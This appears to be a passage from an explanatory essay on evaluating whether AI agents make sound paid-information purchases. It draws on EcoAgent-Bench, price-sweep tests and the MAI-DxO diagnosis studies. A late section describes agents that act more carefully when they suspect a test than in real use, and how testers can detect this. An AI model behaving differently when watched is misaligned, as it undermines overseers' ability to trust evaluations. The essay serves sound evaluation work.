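*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with 304 tasks, each of which gives the agent a question, a list of priced tools and a budget. In the benchmark's invented units, a keyword search of local documents costs 18, opening a document 22, a broader web search 70, an automated research tool 260, and calling in a person 520.

The tasks call for opposite decisions:

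- In 115 tasks, a cheap search returns partial or misleading evidence, and only the research tool can reach the answer.
- In 72 tasks, an ordinary search already turns up the answer, so the research tool is a waste.
- In 107 tasks, the agent has all the evidence and must choose between a cheap model and one that costs eight times as much.
- In 10 tasks, the question rests on a false premise, and the agent should look at the evidence and then stop.

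One question is which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. Finding the answer, Marvel, requires the research tool, and the budget is 480 units. Another is who introduced a fourteenth-century notation system. The answer, John Kukuzelis, is in a local document, and the budget is 90. A simple program that always used the research tool answered the first question for 322 units but spent 364 on the second, about four times its budget. A program that used only cheap searches spent 82 on each question, answered the second and left the first unanswered.

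Wu and colleagues gave these programs the right answer whenever they reached a step that could supply it, so the programs' scores depend only on what they chose to buy. Two programs that always escalated to the expensive option passed 76.3% and 73.0% of all tasks, but only 12.2% and 0% of the 82 tasks with a cheap answer or a false premise. A program can fail most of those 82 tasks and still score well overall because they make up only 27% of the test. The researchers therefore also report the lower of two scores, one for those 82 tasks and one for the other 222.

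Even the lower score leaves out some waste. The cheap model was good enough in 53 of the other 222 tasks, but both programs passed all 222 because the budget covered the expensive model either way.

Language-model agents that chose among the same priced tools did badly:

| Model | All tasks passed | The 222 tasks | The 82 tasks | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 24.0% | 30% | 7% | 207 |
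| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 22% | 6% | 268 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4% | 5% | 97 |

Sonnet went over budget on 74% of the tasks that a cheap search could answer, and Gemini did on 99%. GPT-5.4 spent little overall because it often guessed or gave up. It never bought the research tool on the 115 tasks that needed it. It spent about 2,500 units per task passed, compared with about 860 for Sonnet.

Wu and colleagues then checked whether a larger budget would change GPT-5.4's behaviour. Reaching the answer in those 115 tasks cost about 322 units, which the agent could not afford with a budget of 202 but could with 370 or 644. GPT-5.4 used the research tool in none of the tasks at the lowest budget, one at the middle and three at the highest. This rise from 0% to 3% is small enough to be chance. Gemini did respond to a larger budget, but on the wrong tasks. On the 72 tasks with a cheap answer, it used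 the research tool 1.4% of the time with a budget of 90 units and 19.4% of the time with 480.

Newer models have since replaced all three. One of them, Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, passed 65.1% of tasks and scored 53.6% on the lower measure, but it used a different interface, and the researchers could not recover what it had bought at the listed prices. Chen and colleagues tested even newer models but did not test whether each purchase was worth making. A newer model may or may not have the same faults, so the safest course is for a principal to test the model it intends to use on the kind of decision the principal faces.

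That test also needs the principal's own values. Wu and colleagues define the payoff from a right answer within budget as *R* − λ × cost, where *R* is the worth of the answer and λ is the weight on spending. They can count passes without assigning a number to *R* or λ. For a principal, *R* is in dollars and λ is normally 1, so the test can measure how much money each wrong choice would lose.

### A price sweep

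The simplest test changes only the price of the background report. The supplier from the earlier sections has an 80% chance of being sound. By signing, the principal gains $10,000 if the supplier is sound and loses $30,000 if it isn't. The report is worth $4,600 to this principal. If the instructions say that delay and the manager's time cost nothing, the price is the only cost, so the agent should buy the report below $4,600 and decline it above that.

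| Price of the report | Right choice | Expected loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Buy | $4,550 |
| $500 | Buy | $4,100 |
| $2,000 | Buy | $2,600 |
| $4,000 | Buy | $600 |
| $4,500 | Buy | $100 |
| $4,700 | Decline | $100 |
| $5,000 | Decline | $400 |
| $7,000 | Decline | $2,400 |

Suppose one agent's only mistake is to buy at $5,000, which loses $400, and another's only mistake is to decline at $500, which loses $4,100. Each has made one error in eight, so counting errors would not distinguish them.

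Counting errors can even rank the worse agent higher. An agent that buys at both $4,700 and $5,000 makes two errors and loses $500 in total. An agent that declines only the $50 report, perhaps because it takes the low price as a sign of poor quality, makes one error and loses $4,550.

These losses are averages based on the odds in the instructions, so the score should not depend on whether the supplier turns out to be sound.

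The total also depends on which prices the tester picked. If real reports nearly always cost about $400, the agent's choice at $5,000 hardly matters. The principal should weight each price by how often the agent is likely to encounter it.

With several runs at each price, the sweep also gives the agent's switching price, where it goes from mostly buying to mostly declining. An agent that switches near $920 behaves as if every dollar of cost counted five times, which is the training fault described earlier. An agent that buys at every price is ignoring the price. If it buys at $500, declines at $2,000 and buys again at $4,000, it probably has no stable idea of what the report is worth, and the principal should not let it make this decision alone.

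### Changing one thing at a time

The same method works for the other factors that should affect a purchase. In the starting case, a report costs $1,000 and the agent has plenty of money left, so it should buy the report. Each row below changes one fact.

| What changes | New version | Value of the report | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $4,600 | Decline |
| Stakes | $1,000 to gain, $3,000 to lose | $460 | Decline |
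| Prior odds | 97% chance the supplier is sound | $0 | Decline |
| Remaining budget | $1,000 left, and tomorrow the agent must check another supplier with a 70% chance of being sound | $4,600 today, $5,400 tomorrow | Save the money for tomorrow |
| Whether the answer could alter the decision | The principal has already signed a contract it cannot cancel | $0 | Decline |

If the agent still buys in the second row but declines in the others, it is ignoring the stakes. A test that changed the stakes and the odds together could not show which one the agent had ignored. EcoAgent-Bench has a similar limitation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Its groups of tasks differ in both their questions and their right decisions, so no single change explains a gap between two groups' scores.

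Every change in the table turns a purchase into a refusal, so an agent that refused whenever it saw an unfamiliar detail would pass the whole set. To catch this, the tester should run some cases in reverse, starting with the $5,000 report and cutting its price to $1,000. Other cases should include changes too small to affect the decision, such as a price increase from $1,000 to $1,500.

The tester should also make changes that ought to have no effect on purchases, such as replacing a famous seller's name with an unknown one, replacing "act now to protect your business" with neutral wording, reordering the options, or translating the whole case into another language. Language is worth testing because, when *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* gave models the same medical cases in English and Polish, an exploratory analysis suggested that the cost of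 the tests they proposed varied with the language as well as the model.

Versions that differ in brand should state the same accuracy for the report, because a well-known brand may be evidence of quality in a real market. Urgent wording should not change the deadline, because a real deadline makes delay more harmful.

Language models also sometimes give different answers to identical prompts, so the tester should run the original version twice to measure how often the agent's choice changes anyway. If the choice changes in 5% of identical pairs and in 20% of pairs where only the brand differs, the brand probably accounts for about 15 of those 20 percentage points.

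A change in what the principal says it wants, on the other hand, should often change the purchase:

- "An unsound supplier would stop our production line, so count the loss as $60,000." The report is now worth $6,000, so an agent that declined it at $5,000 should buy it.
- "Nobody outside the company may learn that we are considering this supplier." The agent should decline even at $50, because the order itself would reveal the plan.
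- "I have to decide today." If the report takes three days, it is worth nothing.

The first of these is worth repeating without the dollar figure, since principals often describe a loss without pricing it. The agent should then ask for a figure or state its own estimate, not keep using $30,000.

### Having the principal decide some of the cases

All these tests assume that the principal has stated the stakes correctly. Many principals have never put a number on a bad supplier, and they may find it easier to decide particular cases. A company could run the comparison like this:

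1. Choose about 50 past or realistic cases. Include plenty with high stakes and some close to break-even.
2. Have the principal decide each one without seeing what the agent chose.
3. Give the agent the same cases with the same information.
4. Go through the disagreements together, starting with those that involve the most money.
5. A few weeks later, give the principal ten of the cases again with the names changed.

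A disagreement does not prove that the agent was wrong. Suppose the principal would pay up to $6,000 for the background report, but the stated figures make it worth $4,600. The principal may have assumed a $60,000 loss, perhaps because it was thinking of the stopped production line. In that case the agent needs better instructions.

Another explanation is that the principal has misjudged the evidence. The principal may assume that a flag proves a supplier unsound, when 30.8% of flagged suppliers are sound. The principal should see the calculation and decide again. If it still wants to pay $6,000, someone should ask what the calculation has left out.

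The principal should judge how much a loss would matter to the company. How often suppliers turn out to be unsound is a question of fact, so the agent should rely on the records even when the principal's hunch differs. An agent trained only to copy the principal's choices would also learn the principal's mistakes about the odds.

Principals are inconsistent too, which limits how closely any agent can match them. Suppose a principal gives its usual answer 90% of the time, and its lapses are random. When it sees the same case twice, its two answers agree 82% of the time (81% from two usual answers and 1% from two lapses). An agent that always gave the usual answer would match the principal in 90% of cases. An agent that matches this principal 88% of the time may therefore have almost no room to improve, though the same score would be disappointing if the principal were perfectly consistent.

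How to handle the inconsistency depends on how much a wrong choice would lose. If the principal wavers over paying $4,500 for a report worth $4,600, either choice is fine, because the wrong one loses only $100. If the same report is priced at $500, the wrong choice loses $4,100, so the principal should settle on a written rule, and until then the agent should ask each time.

Sometimes the inconsistency comes from two managers who are each consistent but disagree with each other. Averaging their choices would produce a policy that neither wants, so the company has to choose whose judgement the agent should follow. Short sessions also help, because people who approve many requests soon stop reading them.

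### MAI-DxO and the doctors

A test can compare an agent with skilled people who buy the same information at the same prices, rather than with its principal. Microsoft has done this in medicine, where the purchases are questions, examinations and tests. Its system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth looks for cheaper ways to learn the same thing and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help, and the fifth checks the panel's work.

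Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. (EcoAgent-Bench has the same number of tasks by coincidence.) The test worked as follows:

1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. It asks questions or orders specific tests. A separate language model that holds the full case file supplies the findings, and invents plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ran.
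3. Each round of questions counts as a visit and costs $300. Tests cost what one large American health system charged in 2023.
4. The doctor or AI system commits to a diagnosis, and another model compares it with the published one.

| Who chose the tests | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
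| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All three versions of MAI-DxO in the table ran on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, so the most useful comparison for purchasing is between o3 alone and MAI-DxO with a budget. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but the budgeted panel spent 69% less. Most of the diagnostic skill was already in o3, and the panel mainly stopped it from buying unnecessary tests.

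One patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, spent $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it. The investigation cost $795.

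Other evidence also suggests that models without such a structure overspend. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'.

Whether the extra spending is a mistake depends on what a correct diagnosis is worth. Combining several panels costs $4,788 more per case than the budgeted panel and gets 5.6 more diagnoses right in every hundred cases, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. That would be worth paying to diagnose a treatable cancer, but not a rash that will clear up by itself. The study reports accuracy and cost but does not put a value on a diagnosis, so its results don't show which version a hospital should use.

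*Science* published a larger study in October 2026 that used the same 304 journal cases and added 325 emergency department records. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that accuracy on the journal cases was 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On the emergency records, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. Microsoft says the system's estimated diagnostic costs are a third to a half of those of existing systems, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

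The comparison with physicians is less fair than the one with o3. In the 2025 study, physicians could not use search engines or other outside sources, because the published cases were online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that this took away resources doctors normally rely on, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. In the 2026 study, physicians were right in 22% of the journal cases without references and 36% with them, as 박 reports. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the specialists and hospital teams who would normally handle such cases.

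There is also a more important limitation for judging purchases: none of the patients in the 2025 study was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there, and the study provides little evidence about whether it can recognize when to buy nothing. A test of a purchasing agent needs many cases in which the right choice is to stop.

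The dollar costs are also incomplete, because they leave out pain, the risks of an invasive test and the wait for results. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) gives the example of a patient bleeding between the skull and the brain, who probably needs surgery quickly. A cheap test that takes an hour could be worse for that patient than a faster, more expensive one. A study with real patients, which Microsoft has begun with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, could take such delays into account.

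### How many cases are enough

An agent that makes no errors in 80 test cases may still make them in use. If *n* independent cases produce no errors, the top of a standard 95% range for the true error rate (the Wilson interval) is:

highest plausible error rate = 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

| Cases with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 80 | 4.6% |
| 380 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

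At an error rate of 4.6%, a company that investigates 20 suppliers a month would see about one error a month. If each error meant declining a $500 report worth $4,600, the errors would cost about $3,800 a month. The company may accept this, or run another 300 cases to rule out an error rate that high. Running more cases is usually cheaper, because a simulated purchase costs only the computing.

The test cases have to be different. Running each of eight cases ten times produces 80 results but covers only eight situations, and an agent that misunderstands a ninth will still pass. Repeated runs help measure how consistent the agent is.

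Estimating an average loss in dollars takes more test cases than estimating an error rate, because a few large mistakes can account for most of the loss. The tester can include extra high-stakes cases and then weight the results by how often such cases occur, much as auditors sample large purchases separately.

Comparisons with people need large samples too. In *AgentClinic*, another test of medical agents, three physicians were right 54% of the time (±28.5 percentage points), while Claude 3.5 scored 62.1% (±3.3). Three physicians are too few to show whether the model was better than physicians in general.

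### When an agent suspects a test

An agent may buy more carefully in a test than in use if it can tell that the purchases are not real. A supplier called "Company A", a price of exactly $5,000 and a seller with no website are all clues. Seeing the same supplier at eight different prices in one conversation is a stronger clue, so each run should begin in a new session with no memory of the others.

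Past purchases make the most realistic test cases. The tester can give the agent the same documents, quotes and remaining budget it had at the time, and mix the purchase decision in with its ordinary work. To measure whether the agent acts differently when it suspects a test, the tester can write a second version of each case that is obviously an exercise and compare the agent's decisions in the two versions. If the agent declines useless reports 95% of the time in the exercise and 70% of the time in the realistic version, the principal should rely on the 70% figure.

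If the agent's written reasoning is available, the tester can also search it for remarks about being tested. Such remarks are a reason to make the cases more realistic. Finding none is only weak evidence that the agent didn't notice the test, because it could have noticed without writing that down.

### Testing on live purchases

Tests will still differ somewhat from real use, so the agent should not spend any money in the first live stage. For a month or two, it can record what it would buy while a person decides what to actually buy. The company can then compare the agent's choices with the person's in dollars and give the agent a small spending limit, raising it as the agent's record improves.

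Once the agent is spending, the purchases it declines are the hardest to check. The company can have the software order the $400 report anyway for a random sample of the suppliers the agent considered too safe to investigate. If these suppliers have a 99% chance of being sound, as the agent believes, about 10.8% of the reports will come back flagged, nearly all of them false alarms. If the true chance is 80%, the figure will be 26%.

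In a sample of 50, that is the difference between about 5 flags and 13. An agent that was right about its suppliers would see 13 or more flags in only about one in 500 such samples. The reports would cost $20,000, but an overconfident agent loses about $3,500 on every supplier it fails to investigate, so it would lose about as much on the next six. If the agent is overconfident, the reports are also worth their price apart from the test, provided the company acts on the flags.

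Purchases that the agent does make are easier to monitor. In the supplier case, about one background report in four should change the decision. If 100 reports change only two decisions, the agent is probably buying them for suppliers whose contracts it would have signed anyway.

The company should repeat the price sweep and the one-change tests whenever it switches models or rewrites the agent's instructions. It should also repeat them when sellers change what they offer. A report that now flags half of all sound suppliers is no longer worth $4,600, but an agent that has bought it profitably for a year may keep buying it.
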